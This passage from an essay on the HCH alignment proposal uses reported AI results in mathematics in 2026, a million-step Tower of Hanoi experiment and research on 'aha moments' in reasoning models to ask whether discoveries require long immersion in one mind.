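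However, TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on roughly 9% of them. The other 91% may include the problems that need long immersion. Judging short runs only by their successes ignores the failures, just as judging breaks by the legend of Archimedes ignores the breaks that led to no insight.

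### Larger results and longer work

Some of the most important results took much longer than three hours. In September, OpenAI's agents proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled the Navier–Stokes problem after about 90 years. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026), the company used 10,000 agents and the work took 88 hours. If all the agents ran throughout, they worked for about 100 years in total, but none worked for more than four days.

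This is the closest match to the hope behind HCH, but the agents had some help. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it began after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, had been solved. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had by then worked for almost a year, with extensive help from AI models, and had a breakthrough in August. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had seen their drafts. He says OpenAI told him that it had not looked up user data but didn't answer his question about training. Even a rumour helps, because a team can use it to choose which problem to assign to 10,000 agents.

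The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, relied more openly on one person. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report that Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, guided Claude through months of repeated work.

| Result | Reported length of the work | Agents | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster algorithm for 3-SAT | 14 million output tokens | Not stated | Improved the presentation |
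| Unique Games | Three hours of ChatGPT Pro for an average result in the release | One for most results in the release | Usually wrote one prompt |
| Navier–Stokes | 88 hours | 10,000 | Chose the problem after hearing rumours |
| Riemann hypothesis | Months | Claude, in repeated work | One expert guided it |

Critics of HCH can cite the last row, because Alpöge worked on the most famous of the four problems throughout. But he can't have held the whole proof in his head. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 400 words a page and 250 words a minute, reading them once would take about 6,700 hours. Alpöge may have kept an overview while Claude worked out the details, though it is unclear how much of the overview was his. That arrangement would resemble the compromise of giving a few deliberators much longer episodes than the rest.

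Finished results can pass from one piece of work to another. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page proof from the October release about whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release. Copies in HCH would use lemmas in the same way, but this doesn't show that one agent can take over another's half-formed idea.

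### A million small steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how far hand-overs can go when each step needs very little information. The experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave a language model the current position and the previous move. The model worked out the next move and the resulting position, and then the call ended.

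If each call were right 99.8% of the time, a simple relay would make its first mistake after about 500 moves on average. Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked for each move repeatedly until one answer was ahead by k votes. If the calls make independent mistakes and choose between one right and one wrong answer, with p the chance of the right one, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

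With p = 0.998 and a lead of k = 3 votes, the chance of completing all the moves without an error is over 99%. The real system used the same lead and made no errors. In contrast, the 41 players in Ought's longest relay failed, probably because of one faulty line of code.

But Metcalfe and Wiebe had chosen the Tower of Hanoi as an example of a problem that doesn't need insight. The prompts also contained the strategy for choosing each move, so no call had to discover it. The experiment shows that errors need not accumulate in a long chain, at least when voters rarely make the same mistake. It didn't test whether the chain could have found the strategy.

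### Sudden changes of approach

Models sometimes appear to have insights while solving a problem, when one may write that it has noticed something wrong and start again with a different approach. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described such a passage as an "aha moment". D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such changes of approach in more than a million records of models' reasoning on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. The changes were rare, did not become more common with training and seldom made answers more accurate.

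Prompting the models to reconsider when they were uncertain did help. Schooler's students gained nothing from being told they might be stuck. Models may respond to such advice better than people do, or the timing of the advice may matter. HCH could use the same method by having one deliberator watch for signs of uncertainty in others. However, the models in this study were small, and larger models may change course more effectively.

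Useful sudden changes are rare, which also fits the view that new concepts grow in small steps. In the October release, OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a strip of fixed width, which nobody had proved before. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. OpenAI said this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing.

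### Research without a proof checker

All of these discoveries are mathematical results. When there is no proof to check, a model might reuse existing ideas or stop at its first attempt. Deliberators in HCH could partly correct this by asking for more attempts and different approaches.

Poor judgment would be harder to correct. If copies of a model all favoured the same kind of mistaken idea, they would be bad at checking one another's work, and giving each copy a longer episode might not help.

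In mathematics, a computer program can make up for poor judgment. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, rejects an invalid step however convincing it looks. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account that AI models wrote the Lean proof for 3-SAT and other copies reviewed it. The copies may share blind spots, but Lean's check doesn't depend on their judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind that proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". A theory of ethics can't be definitely tested, so success with theorems is little evidence of whether HCH could recognise a good one.

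A proof can also pass Lean's checks before mathematicians understand it. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that four machine checks of the proof finished without an error within a day of its release. His 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, still left 13 hypotheses to prove on paper. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to need years to work out the proof's ideas for themselves. If HCH produced such a proof, the person could trust the theorem without being able to explain it. For a philosophical question, however, the explanation is most of what the person wants.

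### Immersion before the problem

The largest difference between a model and a deliberator is the knowledge each starts with. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 80,000 years to read them all. Training also gives a model skills that it may be unable to describe. A critic can therefore say that the models had their long immersion before anyone gave them the problem, and that all of it took place in one network.

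This reply creates a problem for the critic. A model's weights ordinarily don't change while it works, so a model that devises a new code for Unique Games does so without building new skills into its weights. Its broad earlier training and the text it wrote while working were enough. Copies of a person in HCH also start with everything that person has learned. If the same holds for people, having the right background matters more in HCH than being able to work on the problem for years.

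The second premise is about how people reach new representations. It could still be true of them even though a model can do without years on the problem, because no person has a background as broad as a model's. The proofs do refute the broader claim that one mind must work on a problem for months to make such discoveries. They are weaker evidence against the third premise, because a single agent that finishes within one window never has to hand over a half-formed idea.
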